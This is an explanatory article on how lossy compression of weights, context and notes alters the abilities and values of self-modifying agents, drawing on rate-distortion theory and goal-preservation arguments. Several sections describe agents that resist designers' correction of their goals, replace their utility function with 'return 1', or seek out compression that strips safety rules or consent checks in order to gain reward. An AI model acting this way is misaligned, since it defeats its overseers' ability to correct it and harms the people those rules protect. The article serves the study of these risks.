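# What lossy compression does to the abilities and values of self-modifying agents

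## What a self-modifying agent stores and what compression removes

A self-modifying agent is a system whose actions can change its own weights, code, memory or goals. Lossy compression stores information in fewer bits by permanently discarding some of it. When a self-modifying agent has limited storage, it must discard some of what it has learned, and the discarded part may be a fact, a skill, or a rule about what it must not do. It matters which of these it loses first, and whether the smaller agent still pursues the same goals as the larger one.

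The idea of programs that rewrite themselves is older than language models. The standard theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a machine that may rewrite any part of its source code at any moment, provided it has first proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future utility. Language models have made looser versions practical because they write and judge code well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, the Darwin-Gödel-Machine-Hyperagents, in which a single editable program contains both an agent that does the task and a "meta agent" that modifies both, so the system can also rewrite its own modification procedure.

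*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving if it changes its own parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience, in order to do better later. The agent must drive the change itself, so a system whose engineers pick the data and schedule the updates is an ordinary trained model. The survey describes evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) finds that today's agents learn mainly by rewriting their instructions and skills, while continuous change to a model's weights remains an open problem. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the same split in its formal definition of an agent, which consists of a frozen language model plus changeable prompts, tools and code.

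### Three stores

A self-modifying agent stores information in three places: its weights, its working context and its long-term notes. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts inside the neural network. They hold the model's ability to use language, its general knowledge and any habits it learned in training. The working context is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment, including instructions, conversation and the results of its tool calls. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model can take in only a limited number. Long-term notes are files, databases or libraries of reusable skills outside the context, which the agent can write to and read in a later session.

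*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies memory similarly, but calls the weights "parametric" memory and text "token-level" memory. It adds a latent form, which consists of internal numerical states. It also describes two points at which selection happens. When an agent forms a memory, it extracts what looks useful for later and leaves out the rest of the record, so its notes are lossy from the start. Afterwards, it may merge entries, settle conflicts between them and delete those of low value.

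*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes the stores in one system. The agent improves a solution over many scored attempts. On each attempt, the code-writing model receives the task, a set of standing rules, a few skills picked from a library and some representation of earlier attempts. All of this must fit within a fixed context budget of 32,000 tokens, so a longer history leaves less room for the rest. After the attempt, another component records lessons for the library.

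The same item can sit in more than one store. "Never send patient records by email" might be a habit from training, a line in the instructions and an entry in a notes file. Losing one of these copies does little harm while the others remain. But an agent that is short of space may not know whether a copy is the only one, in which case losing it can do a lot of harm.

### Lossless and lossy compression

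Rewriting the string AAAAAAAABB as 8A2B saves six characters and loses nothing, since anyone can expand it again. Rewriting it as "mostly A" saves only two characters, and nobody could rebuild the original from it, but the same phrase could describe a mostly-A string of any length.

Weights can be compressed somewhat without losing any information. A common format uses 16 bits per weight, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the rough size of the number) and seven for the finer digits. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found that the eight exponent bits in recent models carry only about 2.6 bits of information. They cut the average weight to about 11 bits by giving common exponents shorter codes. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B shrank from roughly 810 gigabytes to 551, and its outputs stayed identical bit for bit. The sign and finer digits are close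 to incompressible, so this method can save little more, and an agent that must fit into a quarter of its present size has to lose some information.

The loss is easiest to see in quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −0.8 to 1.2 and each gets 4 bits. Four bits can represent 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.133 apart, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one. Weights of 0.25 and 0.30 both become 0.267, so the model loses whatever the difference between them contributed to its behaviour.

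Three other methods recur in this literature. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network, such as whole layers. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and its weights replace the teacher's. Both methods act on the weights, as quantisation does, and von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) note in *UniComp* that engineers often combine them by pruning a model first and then distilling the original into what remains. Compaction acts on the agent's working context, replacing the earlier part with a shorter summary or selection. An agent that condenses its notes does much the same to the third store.

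In *Context engineering*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) calls compaction "lossy by design". In the guide's demonstration, an agent read eight synthetic review documents on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens, and the system then replaced its context with a summary of about 2,783 tokens. A string search of the summary found all three of the central facts tested but none of the three figures from appendix tables. This was one run with six probes, and strings such as "18" and "60" could turn up in a summary for unrelated reasons, so the misses are better evidence than the hits. The guide also covers a milder operation, which deletes old tool results but keeps a record that the agent made the call. If the agent can open the file again, it loses only time, so whether a loss is permanent depends partly on what still exists outside the agent.

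Even for weights, whether compression counts as lossless depends on the measure. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) notes that an uncompressed model's benchmark results already vary by about 1% from run to run, because it picks its words partly at random. The paper calls a compressed copy task-lossless if its accuracy stays within that variation, and achieves this with as few as 3.3 bits per weight. A stricter standard requires the probabilities the copy assigns to each possible next token to overlap with the original's by 99% on average, which took five to six bits. Between these two thresholds, a copy's benchmark accuracy stays within the normal range even though its word choices have measurably changed. In information theory's terms, the rate (the bits allowed) needed for a lossless copy depends on the distortion (the chosen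 measure of how much the errors matter).

### Three things called "values"

The word "values" covers three different objects in this literature, and compression reaches each by a different route.

In the theory of rational agents, a value is an explicit utility function. Everitt and colleagues define it as a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history of actions and observations. The agent tries to make the discounted sum of those numbers as large as it can. Two further components stand apart from it: a belief, which predicts what the agent will observe, and a policy, which picks the next action. Because the parts are separate, an agent can change one and keep the others. In their example a chess-playing program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with "return 1". Its knowledge of chess is intact and its goal has gone.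 (Whether an agent would choose to do this is a separate debate, since there is a well-known argument that agents protect their goals.)

Language models have dispositions but no such function to inspect. After training, for example, a model tends to decline requests for malware, or to tell the truth when a lie would please the user. These tendencies exist only as patterns across the weights, so quantisation, pruning and distillation can all disturb them.

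The remaining sense is a rule in plain text, such as "ask before deleting files", stored in the agent's instructions or notes. This kind of rule is a constraint, which states how the agent must work or what it must not do. Quantising the weights doesn't change the rule's text, but it may change how reliably the model obeys the rule. Compaction can delete the text.

A utility function written as a few lines of code is only partly safe from compression. It takes up almost no space, which makes it look like the safest of the three, but a compressed agent may no longer represent what the function refers to. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn of this problem in agents that edit their own representations. An edit that appears not to reduce reward might remove the distinctions the agent needs for concepts like consent or deception.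 They present this as a theoretical risk and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

### Why the measurements are proxies

Experimenters can't read values directly off a trained model, so they measure behaviour. A refusal score is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A rule-following rate is the share of trials in which an agent keeps to a stated constraint. *UniComp* scores "ethics" with benchmark questions about moral judgements, appropriate actions and the model's awareness of its own role, and reports each result as a percentage of the uncompressed model's. A score of 100, or full retention, means that the compressed model did as well overall, but it may have given different answers, or the same answers for different reasons.

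Refusals are a particularly unreliable proxy for a model's values. A model may decline because it has recognised a danger or because the prompt sounds dangerous. *Silent Alarm* (2026) points to benchmarks in which harmless prompts with alarming wording trigger refusals, and notes that quantisation can raise or lower refusal rates. A compressed model may therefore refuse more often because it understands prompts less well. If it stops refusing, it may have lost the disposition to refuse, or it may no longer recognise that the request is harmful.

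The count also depends on the scoring method. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, scored compressed models with both text-pattern matching and a second language model acting as judge, and put cases where the two differed by 20 percentage points or more in a separate category. Under GPTQ, a common 4-bit quantisation method, the largest loss was 68 points on the study's direct refusal measure, while the largest change was 51 points by the judge model's count.

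The same study measured the direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In every quantised copy examined, that direction had a similarity above 0.97 to the original's, where 1 means identical. The internal trace of the disposition was therefore nearly unchanged, even in models that had stopped acting on it. The sample was small (17 model versions, none larger than about 7 billion weights), and the measurements are not enough to determine whether those models had lost the value or kept it. This uncertainty is a good reason to treat every refusal score only as a measure of behaviour under test.

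### Losing a value and losing the competence to act on it

An agent that checks prescriptions in a hospital could compress itself and lose its record of a dangerous interaction between two rarely used drugs. The next time a doctor ordered both, the agent would approve the order and the patient would be harmed. The agent would still aim to protect patients, and it would block the order at once if shown the page describing the interaction.

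Another agent might be able to recite the interaction when asked but still approve the same prescription, because a summary left out its instruction to hold unsafe orders. Anyone who looks only at the outcome will record the same failure for both agents, even though the first needs a fact restored and the second needs a rule restored. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the first has lost part of its belief, and the second has lost something closer to its utility function.

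A test can often distinguish lost knowledge from a changed goal. The tester can supply the missing fact and see whether the safe behaviour returns, or ask about the fact directly to see whether the agent knows it. Few refusal benchmarks do either, so a drop in a safety score usually mixes the two kinds of loss. In some cases, no test can separate them. For example, if an agent's idea of harm becomes so coarse that it still covers bleeding but no longer covers slow liver damage, the agent has lost knowledge, and its goal has narrowed as a result.

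### Who does the compressing

In most of the experiments, engineers compressed the model, and it had no part in the decision. Von Rad and colleagues, for instance, pruned half of a model's weights or reduced each weight to 4 bits, using the default settings of open-source tools. None of this meets Gao and colleagues' test for self-modification, and they explicitly exclude standard distillation.

Text stores come closer to self-modification. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer chooses when compaction happens, by sending a request or setting a token threshold, and the model writes the summary. OpenAI also offers compaction at a threshold. With long-term notes, the model can decide both when to write and what to keep. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied such agents. It gave one of them strategies distilled from its earlier work and compared its safety before and after.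 The agent's safety declined as its memory grew, though the measures were again a refusal rate and the success rate of attacks.

If an agent ran the engineers' quantisation tool on its own weights at the same settings, it would get the same compressed weights as the engineers would. But it might choose its settings differently. Engineers usually accept a compressed copy because it still does well on tests of general ability, so their findings carry over to an agent that judges its copies the same way. An agent that also tested each copy against its own rules might avoid some of the losses. One that earns more reward without a certain rule might seek out compression that removes it, a pressure that Wang and colleagues consider plausible but support only with a small synthetic study.

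The other condition is access to the original model. An engineer keeps the uncompressed model as a reference, measures drift (any change in behaviour or goals) against it, and can go back to it. An agent that overwrites itself has no such reference unless someone outside stores one, and the compressed copy then decides what to discard next. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* makes the same point about self-modification in general, that updating the agent also changes the source of every later modification. An experiment that compresses a model once and compares it with the original is therefore much more informative about an agent's first compression than about its tenth.

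## Which knowledge a limited memory drops first

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives a way to calculate what a limited memory should drop. The answer depends on how often each thing occurs and how bad each kind of error is, so if either changes, the agent may lose a different part of its knowledge first.

### Rate and distortion

Let X be the information an agent would like to keep and Z the compressed version it stores. A distortion function d(x, z) gives the cost of having z in place of x. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the rate-distortion function in these terms:

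R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

E[d(X, Z)] is the average distortion, and D is the highest average the agent will accept. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the stored version Z contains about the original X. The minimum covers every possible way of compressing X, so R(D) is the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average distortion within D.

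An agent with a fixed memory has the opposite problem, since it knows its bits and wants the smallest error. The distortion-rate function answers this:

D(R) = min E[d(X, Z)], subject to I(X; Z) ≤ R

Both functions describe the best possible compressor, and practical ones do somewhat worse. They also assume the agent compresses many items together. Cover and Thomas (1991) point out in *Elements of Information Theory* that describing two variables jointly takes fewer bits than describing each separately, even when the variables are unrelated. Joint description also lets the agent use only a fraction of a bit per item.

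### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and keeps a daily record of order volume, delivery delay and the gas level beside the battery store. The readings are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 16, 4 and 0.5. The agent has 3 bits a day for the record and measures distortion as the sum of the squared errors.

If the agent stores nothing about a reading, its best guess is the average, and its expected squared error equals the variance, σ². To reduce the error of a Gaussian reading to D, it needs ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, according to *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling*, part of an online textbook from TU Berlin. Each extra bit therefore divides the error by four.

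The best way to share bits among several readings is called reverse water-filling. The agent picks a level θ and gives each reading whose variance exceeds θ just enough bits to bring its error down to θ. A reading with a variance below θ gets no bits, according to TU Berlin. Online notes titled *Rate-Distortion Theory* give the rule as Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²), where Dᵢ is the error left in reading i.

Here θ = 1 uses up the budget exactly. Order volume gets ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, delivery delay gets ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and the gas level gets nothing. If the bits are assigned one at a time, the first cuts the error on order volume from 16 to 4, a reduction of 12. The same bit would have reduced the error on the gas level by only 0.375. The next two bits, one for order volume and one for delivery delay, reduce the error by 3 each. A bit assigned to the gas level would never reduce the error most, so the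 record loses the gas level entirely.

Now suppose the warehouse's owner considers errors on the gas level 32 times as serious. Weighting those errors by 32 has the same effect as multiplying the variance by 32, to 16. The new level θ satisfies θ³ = 16, so θ is about 2.52, and the agent divides its 3 bits differently.

| Reading | Variance | Bits, equal weights | Error | Bits, gas errors × 32 | Error |
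|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order volume | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| Delivery delay | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| Gas level | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.08 |

The errors in the table are in the original units. The new record's total error is about twice the old one's by the unweighted measure (5.1 instead of 2.5), but less than half by the owner's measure (7.6 instead of 18). Someone who saw only the unweighted totals would conclude that the agent had compressed its records badly.

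The loss also has a sharp threshold. At this budget, the gas level gets no bits until its weight exceeds 2, so an owner who considers gas errors 1.9 times as serious as other errors gets the same record as one who considers all errors equally serious. There are also thresholds in the budget itself. With equal weights, the gas level gets no bits unless the agent has more than 4, and delivery delay gets none either once the budget falls to 1 bit.

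No choice of weights is neutral. If the agent had recorded the gas level in a unit about 5.7 times smaller, its variance would have been 16 from the start, and it would have kept its 1.33 bits without anyone giving it extra weight.

### Frequency and importance

In the example, the gas level was dropped because it varied little. Knowledge that is rarely needed also tends to be dropped, because distortion is an average over everything the agent meets. Suppose an agent answers one kind of question a thousand times a day and another kind once a year, and each answer takes the same space to store. If the agent has room for only one, it should keep the rare answer only if getting it wrong is more than 365,000 times as bad. The hospital agent in the previous section, which forgot a dangerous interaction between two rarely used drugs, could have been compressing perfectly well by this standard.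 A doctor would consider that error very serious, but the doctor's view affects what the agent keeps only if someone has included it in the distortion function.

The same issue arises in quantisation, which reduces the precision of a model's weights. Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Price of universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit* that the best way to do this depends on the statistics of the inputs the weights multiply. An agent that estimated these statistics from its everyday work would protect the patterns used in that work, but would have no reason to protect a pattern that matters only in a rare emergency.

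Language models appear to have a cutoff of this kind for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models of known size, from 135 million parameters (weights) to 1.6 trillion, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation across 93 models. Li's explanation is that a model stores the facts that appear often enough in its training data, and that this frequency cutoff is lower for larger models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

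The question-writing procedure partly builds this trend in. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes accuracy more likely to rise with size. The test also compares separately trained models, and a model that someone shrinks after training might lose different facts. (Later sections cover the loss of rare examples after pruning.)

Li also distinguishes facts from skills. Reasoning and following instructions are procedures, and better training can fit them into fewer weights. But a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, that takes about 9 bits. Consistent with this, newer models in the sample did not store measurably more facts than older ones of the same size.

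Among an agent's rules, "Be careful with people's money" is closer to a skill, since one general habit covers many cases. An agent told "Never pay this supplier before the 15th" has to store that rule much as it would a museum's opening year, because it couldn't work the rule out again from anything else it knows. If Li's account holds for rules, the arbitrary ones take the most memory for the number of situations they cover.

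### How many bits a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many bits a language model's weights can store. They trained small models on random sequences, so the models could not predict any token from a general pattern. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write out the data with the model's help, and subtracted this from the data's full size to get the amount the model had memorised.

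As the datasets grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might have stored more.

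Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per parameter by having models memorise random labels. The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest.

The estimates come from different experiments. Morris and colleagues counted every token of a random sequence. Song and Ye showed the model four random tokens and counted only the label that followed, which was worth at most 6.8 bits. Song and Ye also used models with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and trained them in ways that discourage memorising, including heavy weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals. Their longest possible run had about 95,000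 training steps, while Morris and colleagues used a million. Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic facts, which have structure that random sequences lack.

It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes. Song and Ye describe their result as the storage achieved under one training procedure, not the upper limit for the architecture. The same caution applies to the other two figures, so an agent could not find out how much it knows by multiplying its parameter count by 3.6.

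The figures help to show when loss is unavoidable. A copy with b bits per weight can't hold more than b bits of information per parameter. If a model were full at 3.6 bits per parameter, a 3-bit copy would lose at least a sixth of what it held. A model holding only 2 bits per parameter could in principle be compressed to 3 bits without losing any information, although a real quantisation method might still damage it.

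Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, where general patterns help with prediction. When the dataset was small, the models memorised individual passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they memorised less and got better at predicting new text. With enough data, they reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model has to use the same weights for many examples, so it keeps what the examples have in common and loses what was particular to each. This happened during training, as the models took in more data, so it doesn't prove that a finished model loses knowledge in the same order when its weights are stored in fewer bits.

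### The information bottleneck

The warehouse agent wanted to reconstruct its readings. A language model has a different purpose, which is to predict the text that comes next, so it can discard anything in the earlier text that doesn't help. The information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, deals with this case. The best representation minimises the following quantity:

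F = I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

X is the input, Z is the model's internal representation of it, and Y is what the model has to predict. I(X; Z) is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, and I(Y; Z) is the number it provides about the output. The parameter β sets how much weight a bit about Y gets relative to a bit kept about X. When β is close to zero, the best solution is to treat all inputs as the same. When β is very large, the representation keeps everything that helps to predict Y. At any value of β, keeping a detail of the input that has no bearing on Y uses bits without improving the prediction.

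Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, measured these quantities in real language models. They took the internal vectors a model produced for 10,000 samples of web text and measured how strongly each vector pointed along a set of random directions. They then calculated how much more predictable this pattern became given the nearby input or output words. They divided output information by input information to score how well the model had compressed its input, with 1 as the ideal.

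Early in training, the open model OLMo2 7B gained information about the output. As its prediction error levelled off, it began to lose information about the input and moved towards the ideal ratio. A 32-billion-parameter version did the same. A 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then moved slowly away from the ideal. More of its representation encoded single words, and less encoded words in context. This suggests that a small model keeps less information about context, though the comparison is between separately trained models.

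Across 47 open models, better compression scores went with better results on six benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52). Conklin and colleagues measured how much a model's internal state revealed about which of two answers human raters had preferred. This "preference information" correlated more strongly with the benchmark results, at 0.76.

Compression of web text also predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but it did not predict how well a model followed instructions, which preference information did. So a model can be very good at keeping what matters for predicting web text without following instructions well. An agent that judged its own compression by how well it still predicted text could miss a decline in its ability to follow instructions.

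The evidence is indirect, however, because it consists of correlations between models, and nobody removed the preference information to see what would happen. Raters may prefer an answer because it is clear or well formatted, so the measurement covers much more than values. The calculations also use short runs of words in place of the full context, and they allow comparisons between models but don't give the true number of bits in any of them. The theory was also disputed earlier, when 2019 studies of simpler networks found that the compression phase can depend on the type of network and that a network can generalise without it.

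### When distortion means lost reward

For an agent that acts, the cost of an error is often the reward it loses. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, use this as the distortion function:

d(a, e) = Q*(best action) − Q*(a)

Here a is the agent's action and e is its actual environment. Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent's beliefs about its environment replace X, and its action replaces Z. The rate is therefore the number of bits by which its beliefs influence its action. An agent could have a fact in memory and still have too few bits available to act on it.

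Arumugam and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between three actions whose rewards it believed to be around −1, 0 and 1, with some uncertainty about each. They then increased the penalty for using information. When the penalty was small, the agent chose each action with roughly the probability it assigned to that action being the best. As the penalty grew, the agent stopped choosing the worst action, then the middle one, until it always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

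When the penalty for using information was very high, the simulated agent chose at random. This is probably a side effect of the algorithm, which starts from equal probabilities and adjusts them very slowly when the penalty is high. A fixed choice uses no information about the environment, so the agent could have always taken its best single action without any penalty. An agent that is short of capacity should therefore keep a good default and lose its ability to make exceptions. This is worrying because many safety rules are exceptions, such as "do the task as usual, unless the patient is a child".

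The earlier survey by Arumugam and colleagues applies the same idea to an agent's model of the world. The agent learns a simplified world that leaves out anything irrelevant to its performance. One of the survey's measures of distortion is the largest gap in Q* between the real and simplified worlds, across all situations and actions. Rare situations count as much as common ones under this measure, so the agent can't drop a disaster from its model just because it seldom happens.

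The survey also gives a limit on how much reward such an agent will lose over K episodes of H steps each:

expected loss ≤ √(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R)

Γ is a finite constant, R is the number of bits the agent can acquire, and D(R) is the distortion that remains. The first term, the loss from learning, grows with the square root of K. The second term, the loss from acting on a simplified model of the world, grows in proportion to K, so it makes up most of this limit in a long enough life.

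All of these costs are in units of reward, which causes a problem when the reward leaves out something people value. Suppose an agent sells insurance, and its reward depends on the customer's finances (G) but not on whether the customer has consented to the use of their data (V). Suppose also that G and V are independent. The information its action A uses then has two parts:

I(G, V; A) = I(G; A) + I(V; A | G)

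The last term is the number of bits the agent uses to treat customers differently according to consent. If the agent ignored consent but otherwise kept its mix of actions for each financial situation, its expected reward would stay the same and the term would fall to zero. By the agent's own measure, then, the best use of limited capacity is to ignore consent. Switching to the largest gap in Q* doesn't help, because Q* is the same with or without consent, so the gap is zero.

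Even with plenty of capacity, an agent would have no incentive from its reward to check for consent. But if it had picked up the habit in training, it would have no incentive to remove it either. Under a tight memory limit, the habit takes up bits that could earn reward if used elsewhere, so compression gives the agent a reason to remove it.

The habit might survive if consent were linked to something the agent is rewarded for. If customers who hadn't consented often complained and cancelled, the agent would keep as much information about consent as the lost sales justified. The designer could also add a penalty for ignoring consent, but a small one might have no effect. In the warehouse example, almost doubling the weight on gas errors did not get the gas level a single bit of memory.

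## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goals and when it does not

The insurance agent in the previous section had no reason to keep its habit of checking for consent, because its reward did not include consent. If its goal had included consent, the agent could have foreseen that losing the habit would make it worse at achieving that goal, and it could have refused the edit. Whether it would have refused depends on how it judges edits and how reliably it chooses among them.

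### Omohundro's argument

The best-known case that agents would protect their goals comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures.
2. It can predict how an edit to itself would change what it does later.
3. A later version with a different utility function would work towards something else, and so would achieve less by the present one.
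4. The agent picks the option that scores highest by its present utility function.

The agent will therefore turn down changes to its utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot, which would resist being made to value checkers as well because it would then play less chess. To decide this, the robot only has to compare the two futures using its current utility function, so it doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation.

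The premise that the agent has a utility function is doubtful for today's language models, whose dispositions are spread across their weights. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to acquire a utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he points out that a machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one game is worth giving up for the other. A utility function records such trade-offs. His prediction concerns systems that keep improving themselves, so it may not apply to a model that someone has compressed once.

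The premise that a changed goal always leaves the agent worse off also has exceptions. According to Self-Aware Systems, a very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. In both cases, the agent accepts a damaged goal because the alternative is even worse by its original one. Self-Aware Systems calls such situations rare and artificial, but they could be routine for an agent that has run out of memory, because it is in a similar position whenever it has to compress itself.

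### The condition for harmless self-modification

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem and worked out which agents it applies to. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1, which it multiplies by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

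Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals depends on how it calculates the value of an edit. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. Its best possible edit is to replace its utility function with "return 1", as the chess program did in the first section, because every future then gets the maximum score.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore rates all edits to itself as equally good, so it might damage itself by accident.

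A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the edited version would do. A realistic chess program would predict that a version of itself satisfied with any result would win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does equally well by the original utility function. At each step, switching to a worse policy would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent never does it. The theorem assumes that the utility function and the agent's beliefs depend only on events in the world, not on the edits themselves.

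The same distinctions apply to compression. An agent that considers only the memory it saves, and assumes the smaller copy will act as before, makes the ignorant agent's mistake. An agent that lets the compressed copy evaluate its own behaviour is close to hedonistic, because a copy that has lost a rule won't penalise itself for breaking it. A realistic agent has to predict the copy's behaviour and score it by the uncompressed agent's standard.

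Even then, the guarantee covers only situations that can arise under the agent's current policy, so a later version might behave badly in a situation that the agent had ruled out. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a goal they specified wrongly. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

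### A lossy edit that a realistic agent would accept

The theorem protects the agent's total score, so the agent can still give up part of its goal in exchange for something else. Suppose an agent that repairs software is short of memory. A successful repair scores 1, with 0.9 for a working fix and 0.1 for a note telling users what has changed, and a failed repair scores 0. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, so its expected score is 0.60.

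The agent could delete everything it knows about writing notes and use the space for knowledge about code. Its success rate would rise to 75%, and each success would keep 90% of its value:

0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675

This is more than 0.60, so a realistic agent would make the edit. At that success rate, it would accept any edit that kept more than 80% of the value of a success.

The theorem assumes that the agent's first policy is already the best available, so the case doesn't contradict it. An agent short of memory can still improve, but some improvements will make it lose part of what it values.

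The agent's later choices depend heavily on whether it deletes only its skill at writing notes or also the value it places on them. Suppose it deletes both, and later gets enough memory to relearn the skill, though doing so would lower its success rate by one percentage point. Relearning would raise its score from 0.675 to 0.74 under the original utility function. But the edited agent no longer values notes, so it would calculate that its score would fall from 0.675 to 0.666, and it would refuse. Omohundro's argument still applies, but it now gives the agent reason to protect the damaged goal.

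An agent with a separate utility function could avoid this by deleting the skill and keeping the function, which takes up very little space. A realistic agent of this kind will foresee the later refusal and prefer this option. A language model may not have the option, because its weights hold both its ability and its disposition to write notes, and compressing the weights can damage either.

### Agents that make errors

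Real agents choose imperfectly and never have exact knowledge. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem when the agent makes small errors of four kinds, and calculates the most an agent could lose from each. The table gives the results, with examples for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Losses are in units of total discounted utility, counted from the step in question, and the maximum is 10 unless the table gives another figure.

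| Error | What measures its size | Most the agent can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty choice | ε: how far the agent's first choice falls short of the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) at step t | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Faulty utility function | ε: the largest error in the utility of any one step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Faulty belief | ε: the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
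| Faulty discounting | The gap between the agent's γ and a larger, correct γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | About 87 out of 100, if γ* = 0.99 |

Since ε has a different meaning in each row, the figures can't be used to rank the errors by importance. The main difference is that only the limit for faulty choice contains t, the number of steps the agent has taken.

To prove the bound for faulty choice, suppose that the agent's policy at step t is worse than its original one by δ, counting from that step onwards. At step 1, the agent discounted this loss to γ^(t−1)δ. Its first choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1)δ can't have been more than ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The agent also can't lose more than the total available, 1/(1 − γ).

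Tětek and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and it adopts a new policy at every step. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Discounted to step 1, the reward lost from step 67 onward is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096. This is less than the permitted 0.01, so the first policy counts as nearly optimal. Measured at step 67, the loss is everything the agent could still have earned.

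If an agent can't modify itself and its choices are within ε of the best in every situation, it is safe from this because it still uses the same method of choosing at step 67. A self-modifying agent may have replaced that method by then.

More patient agents decline more slowly. If γ is 0.99, the limit takes until step 918 to reach its ceiling, which is then 100. Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about later steps, they have lost at most ε. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add discounting for practical reasons, such as making the calculation manageable, and to still care about the agent's performance at step 67.

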